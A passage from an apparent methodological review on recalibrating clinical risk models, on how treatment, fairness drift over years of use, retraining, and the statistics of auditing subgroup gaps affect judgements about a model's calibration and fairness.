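The right correction depends on which risk the model's user needs to know. To decide whether to start a statin, a doctor needs the patient's risk without one. For planning hospital beds, the risk under usual care is more useful, so recalibrating to recorded outcomes is reasonable. Pajouheshnia and colleagues make a similar distinction and advise against using recalibration to account for treatment when a model is meant to predict untreated risk.

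Excluding treated patients works only if doctors treat at random. Otherwise the patients who remain have lower risks than the population. One remedy is to give extra weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. An untreated patient who had a 75% chance of treatment counts as four people, representing themselves and three similar patients who were treated.

In the simulations by Pajouheshnia and colleagues, this weighting restored the observed-to-expected ratio to 1.00 when the data included everything that influenced treatment. When a strong predictor of both treatment and outcome was missing, the ratio was 0.38, further from 1.00 than the 0.76 obtained by ignoring treatment. Weighting was also very imprecise when doctors treated nearly everyone above a fixed risk threshold, because the data then included hardly any untreated high-risk patients. This imprecision is a problem for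 hospitals whose doctors follow a model closely.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (August 2026) applies a related method to comparisons between groups. It has three main steps:

1. Estimate each patient's outcome under a reference condition, such as no treatment. The estimate combines a model of the outcome with a model of who gets treated, and it is right on average if either model is right.
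2. Subtract the predicted risk from the estimated outcome.
3. Search for patient characteristics that divide the population into subgroups with different average errors, and keep only divisions that chance is unlikely to explain.

The framework's simulations used a treatment that cut risk by 90% and gave one subgroup about five times the odds of receiving it. When the model was well calibrated, the method wrongly reported a difference in 4.8% of samples of 1,000 patients, close to the intended 5%. It detected a difference 94% of the time when miscalibration was large.

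The real-data example was less demanding. It used 30,510 patients from a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, with the older drug, streptokinase, as the reference condition instead of no treatment. The method assumes that there are no unrecorded reasons for treatment. Such reasons were not a concern in this trial, which assigned the drugs at random, but they are in ordinary hospital records.

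Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose adding the prevented events back to the recorded count. Suppose a model flags 200 patients, 20 of whom have the event, so its positive predictive value appears to be 10%. If the model led to 100 extra treatments and each lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, it prevented about 10 events. The corrected value is 30 out of 200, or 15%.

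In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms and the uncorrected positive predictive value about 65% too low. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. Ansari and colleagues warn that without the correction, hospitals might update or abandon models that are working well. Their method requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect and assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. A correction for each group would need an estimate of the treatment's effect in that group, which is harder to obtain.

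Sometimes treatment is not the main reason that recorded risk falls below predicted risk. Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, examined 3.9 million English patients and found that a model fitted to data from before 2010 overestimated risk in later years. Accounting for the downward trend in cardiovascular disease lowered average predictions by 35.7% in women and 33.2% in men. If statins had caused the trend, lowering the predictions would have meant advising many patients against the drug that was protecting people like them. But after adjustment for statins started during follow-up, the reductions were still 33.3% and 32.7%, so statins explained little of the trend. A correction therefore looks justified, although the adjustment did not cover other preventive treatments.

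### Should a hospital find the cause first?

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that hospitals and researchers should investigate why a model is miscalibrated before adjusting it. In their main example, researchers build a model of cancer recurrence at Hospital A, and Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The model is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. Whether the original or the recalibrated model is better depends on the details.

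| Pathology at the two hospitals | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Hospital A is typical and Hospital B is unusual | The original model in most places |
| Hospital B is typical and Hospital A is somewhat unusual | The recalibrated model in most places |
| Both approaches are common | Whichever model matches a hospital's own approach |
| Three approaches are common | One of three models, matched to the approach |
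| Hospital A is typical and Hospital B is about to adopt its approach | The original model, even at Hospital B |

Swaminathan and colleagues think that using the recalibrated model automatically would probably cause outright harm in the first and last cases. The first is a problem mainly if other hospitals adopt the correction, since the recalibrated model still suits Hospital B's own patients. The last is a stronger objection because the correction would be wrong even for the hospital that made it.

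They also argue that knowing the cause of a problem is more useful at other sites than a correction fitted at one site, which does not carry over. For example, a family history of prostate cancer predicted the disease more strongly in clinical records than in research data, probably because researchers ask every participant about relatives, while doctors tend to note only remarkable cases. Anyone using such a model can check how their own clinic records family history. Fitting a correction at every site would be impractical for many of the roughly 5,000 American hospitals with intensive care units, some of which have fewer than five intensive-care beds.

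The argument applies especially to group recalibration. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a study that found the Framingham heart disease model overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. The study's researchers adjusted the model for each population without discussing why it had overestimated risk. A lower recorded rate in one of these groups could reflect lower risk, missed diagnoses or better treatment, and only lower risk clearly justifies lower predictions for untreated patients.

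Causes are often hard to establish. Most of the examples that Swaminathan and colleagues collected are plausible but untested explanations. They list two possible reasons why one model of heart and metabolic disease overestimated risk in an Australian study. Patients may have used more statins and blood pressure drugs, or the study may have defined cardiovascular disease differently. Lowering the predictions could be right if the definition explains the overestimate, but it would be a mistake if the drugs explain it and doctors use the model to decide who gets them.

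Waiting for a full explanation could harm patients more than an imperfect correction would. Swaminathan and colleagues themselves give the example of a patient who misses preventive treatment because a miscalibrated model puts their risk of a heart attack at 2% when it is 40%. Mishra and colleagues say that researchers should consider recalibrating whenever there is evidence that a model's clinical usefulness could be meaningfully improved. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, a review of models for people with type 2 diabetes, goes further and says local recalibration should be "the rule, not the exception". *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends checking an intensive-care model every quarter and refitting its correction whenever calibration moves outside a set tolerance.

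The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Swaminathan and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible, that partial understanding is still useful, and that recalibration can follow. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, likewise recommends finding the cause before deciding whether to retrain or recalibrate. A reasonable compromise is to make a provisional correction when the error is large and the outcome is hard to miss, while continuing to look for the cause. An automatic correction is riskier when the recorded outcome depends on who gets tested, or when doctors act on the model's predictions.

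### Checks that can separate the causes

When a model appears to overestimate risk in one group, a few checks can help a hospital choose between the main explanations. The table shows the usual result under each explanation.

| Check | The group's risk really is lower | Records miss events | Treatment prevents events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart review of patients with no recorded event | Few missed events | More missed events than in other groups | Few missed events |
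| Second measure of illness, compared at the same predicted risk | Group is healthier | Group is as ill as others, or more so | Group is as ill as others before treatment |
| Testing and treatment rates at the same predicted risk | Similar to other groups | Less testing | More treatment |

Chart review means reading patients' full notes instead of relying on diagnosis codes. In the first example, 850 patients in group B have no recorded event, but 50 of them had one. A random sample of 200 of those 850 charts should turn up about 12 missed events, while a similar sample from group A should turn up none. The hospital could then estimate group B's true rate as 15% plus about 6% of the remaining 85%, or about 20%, and recalibrate to that figure. Reviewers should not know what the model predicted. They will still miss any illness that left no trace in the notes.

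A second outcome measure can reveal some of that illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the same algorithm score, Black patients' average blood sugar, measured by HbA1c, was 0.6 percentage points higher and their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher. They also checked that the care programme had not changed these measurements enough to make the comparison misleading. A second measure can also have errors. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are not equally accurate across racial groups.

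For outcomes that require a test, such as diabetes, the hospital should compare how often it tests each group and how often the results are positive. Suppose doctors test 500 of 1,000 patients in one group and find 100 cases, but test only 250 of 1,000 in another and find 75. The second group has fewer recorded cases (7.5% against 10%), but 30% of its tests are positive, compared with 20% in the first. Doctors may be testing the second group only when they strongly suspect the disease, and so missing milder cases. The same figures could also arise if fewer patients in the second group have symptoms but their disease is more severe. Testing a random sample of the untested patients in both groups would show whether doctors are missing more cases in the second.

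## Whether gaps narrow over years of use

A model that is well calibrated in every group after recalibration can become less accurate for some groups later, as treatments improve, hospitals change how they record diagnoses, and different people seek care. Hospitals that maintain their models usually rely on population-level updating, which applies one new adjustment to all patients. A ten-year study of American veterans found that this improved overall performance more than it narrowed the gaps between groups, and that it sometimes left a gap larger than it would have been without updating.

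### How drift can widen or narrow a gap

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, attribute drift to changes in clinical practice, patient populations and information systems. They define fairness drift as drift that differs between groups. If hospitals everywhere get better at preventing readmissions, a model's predictions may become too high for all patients. If some clinics adopt a new way of coding diagnoses, predictions may get worse only for the patients who use those clinics.

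The table gives the average error in predicted risk, in percentage points, for two imaginary groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Both groups drift equally | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Only group B drifts | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Only group A drifts | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The gap disappears when group A's predictions get worse and group B's stay the same, but neither group benefits. An update that repaired group A's predictions would bring back the two-point gap. Something similar happened among the veterans.

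An overall figure can also make a change limited to some patients look like a general decline. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee uses a model called VSAIL to predict suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. During its first year, staff would have had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who had the outcome. In February 2021 the number rose to 136 because the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader population. Among the kinds of patients the model had covered from the start, the number was only 22.

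The same hospital's readmission model, LACE+, had a stable observed-to-expected ratio for two and a half years, but the ratio may have begun to fall in the last year of the study. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that this could mean worse calibration or better care. If the ratio fell in only one group, the hospital would have to find out whether calibration or care had changed before lowering that group's predictions, since successful treatment can make a sound model appear to overestimate risk.

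### A maintenance system, step by step

The simplest way to handle drift is to update a model on a fixed schedule. The American College of Surgeons retrains one of its models twice a year. A schedule can be too slow when conditions change suddenly. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, cite a sepsis model that produced 43% more alerts in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic and had to be switched off for a time. They tested a system that monitors calibration continuously and recalibrates the model only when calibration worsens.

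The system starts with a calibration curve that moves as new outcomes arrive. The curve converts a predicted risk p into q, the current estimate of how often patients with that prediction have the event. In its simplest form it uses the same formula as logistic recalibration, logit(q) = a + b·logit(p). An ordinary analysis would estimate a and b once, from a fixed set of patients. Here the system adjusts them a little each time it learns a patient's outcome y, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

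a_new = a + η·(y − q)

b_new = b + η·(y − q)·logit(p)

This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and η is the step size. Suppose q is 10% and η is 0.01. A patient who has the event raises a by 0.009, and one who doesn't lowers it by 0.001. If one patient in ten has the event, the one rise and nine falls cancel out and the curve stays where it is. If only 7% have it, the falls outweigh the rises, and the curve sinks until q is close to 7%. A larger η lets the curve react faster but also makes it fluctuate more by chance. Davis and colleagues used Adam, a technique that adjusts the step size automatically.

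The system then measures the distance between the model's prediction and the curve for each patient. If the model predicts 10% and the curve is at 7%, the error is three percentage points. An algorithm called Adwin (adaptive windowing) keeps a record of recent errors and repeatedly divides it into an older part and a newer part. It raises an alarm if the newer errors are larger on average by more than chance is likely to explain. Davis and colleagues used a one-sided version that ignores improvements.

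Adwin also selects the patients the system uses for the update. It drops the older part of the record and keeps the recent patients, whose outcomes reflect how the model performs now. After an abrupt change, the system can therefore fit the new correction without years of data from before the change.

Finally, a statistical test determines whether to keep the current model, shift the intercept, refit the intercept and slope, or fit a more flexible curve. The test is designed to select the smallest change that adequately improves predictions for future patients, which limits the risk of overfitting when there are few recent patients.

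None of these steps uses the patient's group, so the system can easily miss a problem in a small group. Suppose women make up 10% of patients, the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, and the true risk rises to 15% for women but stays at 10% for men. The overall rate is then 10.5% and the curve settles there, so the system measures an error of half a percentage point when the error for women is five points. If the alarm goes off, the correction raises everyone's prediction to 10.5%, which is still 4.5 points too low for women and is now half a point too high for men. If men's risk had meanwhile fallen to about 9.4%, the two changes would have cancelled out and the curve would not have moved.

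### Ten years of surgery in the veterans' health system

Davis and colleagues tested the system on 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They built three models to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. The models were based on the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator, which surgeons and patients use to discuss the chance of complications. Each was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and none used race or ethnicity.

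The researchers trained the models on operations from 2013 and followed them from 2014 to 2023. They ran two versions of each model, one that never changed and one that the system could recalibrate. Every quarter they compared Black with White patients and women with men. Other racial groups were too small for quarterly comparisons.

The system recalibrated the mortality model twice (in 2014 and 2018), the readmission model six times (twice in 2014, once each in 2017 and 2018, and twice in 2020) and the pneumonia model four times (in 2014, in 2016 and twice in 2020). All three models needed a correction in 2014, their first year of use. The four corrections in 2020 probably reflect the pandemic, when the rates of all three outcomes were unusual.

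Without updates, accuracy and calibration worsened over time in all three models, most in the readmission model. Updating kept the mortality and pneumonia models well calibrated but did not restore their accuracy, while in the readmission model it restored both accuracy and calibration. The readmission rate had fallen from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so the original model had probably come to overestimate risk and raise too many false alarms at its threshold of 8.8%. Recalibration seems to have removed many of these false alarms, but it also reduced sensitivity below its starting level.

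The table summarises what happened to the gaps in accuracy (the share of patients classified correctly) and calibration (measured by the integrated calibration index).

| Outcome | Accuracy gap by race | Accuracy gap by sex | Calibration gap by race | Calibration gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | No widening reported | Widened, but less with updating | Stable with or without updating | Narrowed without updating |
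| Readmission | Stable with or without updating | Widened, but updating nearly restored it | Stable until a rise in 2023 | Tended to be larger with updating in later years |
| Pneumonia | Widened, and updating did not close it | Widened with or without updating | Stable until a rise in 2023 | Narrowed without updating, larger with it in later years |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how well these models served patients. In the 2013 test data, the mortality model classified 77.6% of patients correctly, but a rule that flagged nobody would have been right about 99% of the time, because only about 1% of patients died. For outcomes this rare, accuracy mostly measures how seldom the model raises a false alarm. At the start, accuracy was 9 to 12.5 percentage points higher for women than for men in the three models, and women had fewer false alarms. But the readmission and pneumonia models also missed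 a larger share of women's complications, with sensitivity 14 and 18 points lower for women than for men.

### Gaps between Black and White patients

Davis and colleagues describe a widening accuracy gap by race only for pneumonia. Accuracy fell for both groups, but further for Black patients. Updating raised accuracy in both groups, but the gap remained. In the 2013 test data, accuracy had been 1.3 points higher for Black patients, so the faster decline would first have eliminated this difference and then made accuracy lower for them.

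Recalibrating the models separately by race might not have closed this gap in accuracy either. The calibration gap between Black and White patients showed no significant trend in any model, whether measured by the integrated calibration index or the observed-to-expected ratio. If the predictions were about equally well calibrated in both groups, the growing difference in accuracy more likely came from a change in how risk was distributed, and group recalibration can't remove such a difference. For instance, more Black patients may have had predicted risks above the 3.7% threshold and so received more false alarms.

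The results for the readmission model were more encouraging. Its overall performance declined more than that of the other two, but it declined about equally for Black and White patients, and the gaps in accuracy and calibration hardly changed. Updating the model with one correction for everyone then improved calibration in both groups and was enough to repair the drift, although it did nothing about any gap that existed from the start.

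The calibration gap rose during 2023 for both readmission and pneumonia. The rise could be the start of a lasting change or a brief fluctuation, and the study ended too soon to tell which.

### Gaps between women and men

The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three original models because men's accuracy fell faster. Updating brought the readmission gap back to near its original size and slowed the growth of the mortality gap without stopping it. For pneumonia, Davis and colleagues found no sign that updating changed the trend (p-values of 0.73 to 0.75). They still say in their discussion that updating relieved some of the widening, but the test doesn't support that claim.

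In the original mortality and pneumonia models, the calibration gap between the sexes narrowed over the years. In the pneumonia model, the gap narrowed because predictions got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. Updating improved calibration more for men than for women, so in later years the gap was larger in the updated model than in the original. The readmission model followed a similar pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

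Updating the pneumonia model gave men better predictions without making women's worse, though women could fairly complain that they benefited less. A hospital that judged the model only by its calibration gap would have wrongly concluded that not updating it was fairer.

Women benefited less, probably because men accounted for 91% of the operations and so dominated the corrections. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023, so their influence on the corrections would have grown only slowly.

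These calibration gaps were small in absolute terms. In the 2013 test data, the average error was at most 0.4 percentage points larger for women than for men in any model, and this difference could have been due to chance. Pneumonia followed only 2.3% of operations, however, so an error of 0.4 points would still matter to a patient whose predicted risk was near the threshold.

### Keeping a separate correction for each group

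All the updates in this study were population-level, so it did not test group recalibration. Davis and colleagues write that earlier evaluations of maintenance methods had not examined whether those methods could prevent or correct fairness drift. They call for new methods to monitor drift within groups and to consider group performance when choosing an update.

One approach is to run the maintenance system separately in each group. In the earlier example, a curve for women alone would climb towards 15%, the alarm would go off, and the system would raise women's predictions without changing men's. This should keep calibration gaps small if each group has enough patients.

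The number of patients required is a serious obstacle outside large health systems. The veterans' hospitals operated on about 3,700 women and 36,500 men in an average quarter. A hospital with 1% of that volume would treat about 37 women and 365 men. If the readmission rate rose from 8% to 10%, it would take about 740 patients for the change to equal two standard errors. The hospital would treat that many men in six months but would need five years to treat that many women, and by then the rate might have changed again.

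Hospitals could pool their data to shorten the wait. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that small organisations might use health information exchanges, which share records between providers, to monitor and update models together. This would work best if drift affected the group similarly at every hospital. A system could also pull each group's correction towards the one for everyone, but it would then react more slowly when a small group really changes.

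A group correction that nobody maintains can create a gap. Suppose a hospital finds that its model predicts a 10% risk for a group of patients whose true risk is 15.5%, and raises their predictions to match. Five years later, better access to care has brought their risk down to 10%. The correction now makes their predictions 5.5 percentage points too high, while the original model would have been right. If the group is small, an alarm that tracks only the whole population may never detect the error. Hospitals that recalibrate by group therefore need to keep checking each group's calibration.

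Some hospitals can't make these corrections, because the licence for a commercial model may forbid local recalibration. If a gap emerges, they can report it to the vendor, or stop using the model until the vendor fixes it. Davis, Walsh and Matheny say there is no guidance on how much a gap must change to justify pausing the model. Switching off a model that has become less accurate for one group also takes it away from the other groups, and perhaps from patients in the affected group whom it still helps.

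### Retraining models for children with diabetes

Hospitals can also respond to drift by retraining a model, which, unlike recalibration, can change how it ranks patients within a group. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of retraining in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*. They used four American datasets on type 1 diabetes, with about 11,300 weeks of glucose readings from 496 people under 20, most of them children.

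The models predicted whether a child would have a high-risk week, defined as one with more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar (glucose above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours). The researchers divided each dataset into six chronological batches and assigned each child to one batch. They then compared a model that never changed with models retrained on the latest batch only, on all earlier batches, or on a random sample of earlier data about as large as one batch.

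The table shows the average gap in sensitivity between two groups, in percentage points.

| Groups compared | No retraining | Latest batch | Random sample | All earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Older and younger | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Lower and higher caregiver education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Lower and higher household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Retraining on all earlier data gave a smaller gap than no retraining in all four comparisons. It also raised the average AUC from about 0.6 to 0.65, which is still poor. Gaps in AUC did not shrink in the same way. For example, the AUC gap by caregiver education rose from 0.07 without retraining to 0.10 with retraining on all earlier data.

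Bilionis and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their conclusion that retraining on the latest batch consistently made disparities worse. That strategy produced the smallest sensitivity gap between girls and boys. In the other three comparisons it did worse than using all the earlier data, but it did worse than no retraining only for age, by one point.

The random sample was about the same size as a batch but gave results close to those from all the data, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The sample probably did better because its weeks came from more children. Ten weeks from one child usually contain less information than one week from each of ten children, and a model trained on few children is likely to fit some groups badly by chance. A hospital choosing which recent patients to use for a group correction faces a similar trade-off between up-to-date data and data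 from a wide enough range of people.

All these results come from very small groups. Each dataset had between 99 and 181 participants, so a batch averaged roughly 17 to 30 children, who were then split into two groups. The averages have no margins of error, and a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance. The datasets also came from clinical trials that followed each participant for at most 57 weeks, so the study simulates repeated updating but doesn't show how gaps develop over many years.

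Retraining can also reverse the advice for a child whose condition hasn't changed. Bilionis and colleagues counted a child's predictions as unstable if more than 20% of them flipped between successive versions of the model. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income households, and for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones. The differences by sex and caregiver education were smaller. Recalibration can flip decisions too, but at a given threshold all the flips within a group go the same way, so a doctor can at least explain that the hospital has raised or lowered its estimates for everyone in the group.

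The researchers also tried withholding predictions for children who were unlike those in the training data. This narrowed the gaps by income in one dataset but widened the sensitivity gap by age in another. The system withheld more than a tenth of weekly predictions for 8.4% of lower-income children, compared with 5.3% of higher-income children. Withholding the least reliable predictions may make the remaining ones look fairer, but children get no help from the model when their predictions are withheld.

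### Did anyone's care change?

Even a lasting improvement in predictions helps patients only if it changes their care. Two programmes in use at large hospitals come closest to testing this, but neither compared patients' care before and after a correction for group gaps.

CHARTwatch is an early warning system for patients on the general medicine wards of a Canadian hospital. It estimates their risk of dying in hospital or needing intensive care. *From compute to care* reports that the system runs every hour, using demographic details, laboratory results and vital signs. When a patient becomes high risk, it sends an alert to the phones of the medical team and the charge nurse. Doctors also see updated risk groups in the software they use to organise their work, and charge nurses get an email twice a day. An alert is supposed to start a set sequence of reassessment and care planning, though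 doctors can still use their own judgement.

An equity evaluation of the system compared patients treated before its launch with those treated between late 2020 and mid-2022. The system had similar sensitivity across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood, but it raised more false alarms among the oldest patients. After the launch, staff recorded vital signs more often in all the groups and prescribed more antibiotics.

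The most striking change was in the share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. This order records whether a patient should be resuscitated if their heart stops. The share did not change significantly among other patients. Staff had previously documented these decisions less often for homeless patients, so the increase may mean that doctors were starting to have conversations they had neglected. But an order doesn't show how well the doctor explained the choice, or whether it reflected what the patient wanted.

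Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.6% of patients, not counting those in palliative care. No single group had a statistically significant change in deaths or in transfers to intensive care, which is unsurprising when deaths are so rare. The evaluation had no usable data on patients' race and no record of how doctors responded to individual alerts. Because it only compared two periods, other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the results.

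The main study of CHARTwatch's effects had a stronger design. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, reports that the study compared 13,649 general medicine admissions with 8,470 admissions to specialist wards without alerts. A similar comparison for each group would help separate the effect of the alerts from changes that were happening anyway.

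The CHARTwatch results are better evidence that a well-organised response helps than that prediction gaps narrowed. The model's sensitivity was already fairly even across groups, and the hospital did not recalibrate it by group between the two periods. The rise in code status orders probably came from the alert's instructions for staff to discuss goals of care. A more accurate risk estimate without those instructions might have changed very little.

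The second programme, BE-FAIR, is a nine-step procedure for finding and reducing bias in risk models. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at UC Davis Health in California. The health system's model predicted hospital admissions and emergency visits over the next 12 months. Care managers used it, with advice from primary care doctors, to decide which patients to contact. The team tested the model on 114,311 patients.

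The model's predictions were much too high for everyone because the developers had trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. At the same predicted risk, Black and Hispanic patients had about 14% higher odds of an unplanned admission than White patients, if the reported figures are logarithms of odds ratios, as the methods suggest. Their inflated predictions were therefore closer to the truth, which is how the paper can describe the model both as underpredicting their risk relative to White patients and as slightly better calibrated for them.

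A single correction for everyone could fix the inflated predictions, but only a correction by group would move Black and Hispanic patients up the list relative to White patients with the same original score. Patients' order on the list matters because the team chose its cut-off score of 60 to match the number of patients staff could contact.

Equalising sensitivity and improving calibration would require opposite changes for Black patients. At the cut-off of 60, the model identified 51% of the Black patients who would have an unplanned admission, compared with 39% of the White patients. Equalising sensitivity would mean contacting fewer Black patients or more White patients. However, 34% of the Black patients above the cut-off had an admission, compared with 20% of the White patients, and the calibration results also suggest that the model underestimated Black patients' risk relative to White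 patients'. Better calibration would therefore mean contacting more Black patients.

UC Davis Health kept the same cut-off for everyone. Gupta and colleagues report that this reduced potential bias for some groups while making full use of staff time. The team also trained staff to collect missing information and respond to patients' concerns about mistreatment, and had them call at different times of the month to reach people who had trouble answering the phone.

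Those changes could matter more to patients than a small adjustment to their predicted risk, because a patient who never answers the phone gets no help, however accurate the prediction. But the study does not report a comparison of outreach, enrolment or hospital admissions by group before and after the programme. To find out whether BE-FAIR narrowed gaps in care, the health system would need to count how many high-risk patients in each group staff reached, how many enrolled, and how many later needed hospital care.

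## How to tell whether an update narrowed a gap

A hospital can judge an update better by running the old and new models on the same patients than by comparing the gap between two groups before the update and a year later. Patients and care will also have changed during that year, so the before-and-after comparison isn't enough by itself. Even when both models are run on the same patients, chance can hide a real change or suggest a false one, and the gap can narrow because predictions got worse for one group.

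### Scoring the same patients with both models

Ceross and Zhu (2026) describe a paired comparison in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. The auditor keeps a copy of the original model and, in each reporting period, runs both it and the updated model on the same new patients once their outcomes are known. These patients' records must not have been used to train either model or to make any decision to update.

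For each model, the auditor subtracts one group's sensitivity from the other's and ignores the sign, which gives the absolute gap. The effect of updating, D, is the average difference between the two models' absolute gaps:

D = (1/T) · Σ (|g_updated,t| − |g_original,t|)

For each period, the auditor subtracts the original model's gap in sensitivity from the updated model's, then averages the differences across periods. A negative result means that updating narrowed the gap on average. For example, if the original model's gap is 8 percentage points in the first period and 6 in the second, and the updated model's is 5 and then 7, the differences are −3 and +1, and their average is −1. The auditor does the same calculation separately for the false-positive rate.

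D weights every period equally, so an early improvement can outweigh a later deterioration, as it does here. A hospital deciding whether to keep the current version should also look at the latest period separately.

Testing both models on the same patients usually makes the comparison more precise, because patients whom both models classify the same way don't contribute to any change in a group's sensitivity. In simulations by Ceross and Zhu, the correlation between the two models' predictions roughly halved the variance of D when both gaps favoured the same group, but raised it by about half when the update reversed the gap. Pairing doesn't help if the recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group, because both models are tested against the same faulty records.

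### How chance inflates a gap

Suppose a model has the same true sensitivity in two groups, and sampling error makes the estimated gap +3 points in half of all audits and −3 in the other half. The estimates average zero, but their absolute values average 3. If the true gap were 10 points, the same errors would give estimates of 7 and 13, which still average 10. Ignoring the sign therefore inflates small gaps much more than large ones.

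Ceross and Zhu give an example in which the original model has a sensitivity of 50% in both groups, while the updated model has 50% in one and 55% in the other. The true change in the gap, D, is therefore an increase of 5 points. With 500 patients who have the event in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger one, chance adds an average of 1.99 points to the original model's gap but only 0.04 to the updated model's, so the expected estimate of D is about 3.05 points. By symmetry, an update that removed a 5-point gap would appear, on average, to remove only about 3 points.

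| Patients with the event in each period (smaller group, larger group) | Expected estimate when the true change is +5 |
|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 0.86 |
| 100 and 400 | 1.67 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 3.05 |

Adding periods of the same size does not correct this error. Averaging over ten periods cuts the estimate's standard deviation to about 32% of its single-period value, but the estimate still centres on 3.05, so the interval narrows around the wrong number. In 2,000 simulated audits of ten periods each, a standard 95% interval contained the true change only 12% of the time. It correctly indicated an increase in 58% of the audits and never indicated a decrease, so it was a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

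Adding patients to each period helps, but few hospitals have enough. At a base rate of 10%, getting 500 patients with the event requires 5,000 patients from the smaller group in every period. Even the veterans' hospitals would have had at most about 85 women with pneumonia in a quarter.

With small groups, the estimated change in the gap can even have the wrong sign. In another simulation, with 25 patients who had the event in one group and 100 in the other, updating widened the gap by five points in seven periods and narrowed it by five in the other three, so the true D was +2. The original gap was near zero in the seven periods and 15 points in the three. Random variation therefore masked most of the widening but only about a quarter of the narrowing, and the expected estimate was about −0.4. One interval method falsely indicated a reduction in 136 of 2,000 audits and correctly indicated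 an increase in only 70.

The same problem affects summaries of many groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the observed variance between groups is, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance. A hospital that splits its patients into many small groups will therefore tend to find large disparities even if there are none. Lum and colleagues propose a corrected estimate, and in their example from income data, differences that had seemed statistically significant no longer were. With only two groups, reporting the gaps with their signs avoids this inflation.

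### More verdicts and more mistakes

Ceross and Zhu also tested how often different intervals lead to the right conclusion. They simulated people with ten predictors each and assigned a fifth of them to the smaller group. The relationship between the predictors and the outcome changed over time in that group only. They fitted the original model, a logistic regression, to 5,000 people, and refitted the updated version on recent data three times over ten periods. They created 20 such histories and audited each one 100 times, with 1,250 new people per period.

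An audit's result counted as a reduction if the whole interval for D was below −0.5 percentage points, an increase if it was all above +0.5, and no important change if it lay entirely between those limits. Any other result was inconclusive. The test compared two standard ways of calculating the interval. The percentile method resamples the patients thousands of times, recalculates D each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. The basic method reflects the percentile interval around the original estimate, so the interval has the same width but often a different position.

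| Interval for the sensitivity gap | Contained the true change | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

The basic interval gave nearly five times as many correct verdicts as the percentile interval, but 14 times as many incorrect ones, including 13 false reductions. In one of these, updating had widened the gap by 2.1 points, but the estimated change was −1.9. The percentile interval ran from −3.2 to 1.6 and was inconclusive, while the basic interval ran from −5.4 to −0.6 and indicated a reduction. A hospital that tried both intervals and reported the one with a clear answer would have reported a reduction when the gap had widened.

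Neither interval is always better. In the earlier example with a true change of +5, the basic interval contained the true value 69% of the time, compared with 12% for the percentile interval. The researchers chose the setting in the table after seeing earlier results, so the contrast it shows may be larger than usual. The most cautious method they tried guarantees at least 95% coverage, but in one audit it gave a range of −7.6 to 7.7 points, compared with −0.6 to 0.9 for the percentile interval.

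Most hospitals should expect an inconclusive answer about whether an update narrowed a gap in sensitivity. Audits using the percentile interval reached a correct conclusion only 4% of the time with 1,250 people per period, and 57% of the time with 20,000.

### Narrowing a gap by making someone worse off

An update can narrow a gap just by making predictions worse for the better-served group, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls levelling down. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that replacing some of a model's predictions with coin tosses would also reduce a gap. Drift can also narrow a gap this way without any update, as Davis and colleagues found when pneumonia predictions for men got worse in the veterans' hospitals.

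Ceross and Zhu studied a model that predicted whether people in American census records were employed. Regular updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 percentage points, even though the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When the researchers weighted each record by the number of people it represented, the gap for the same predictions widened by 0.53 points. An auditor therefore has to specify the population as well as the measure.

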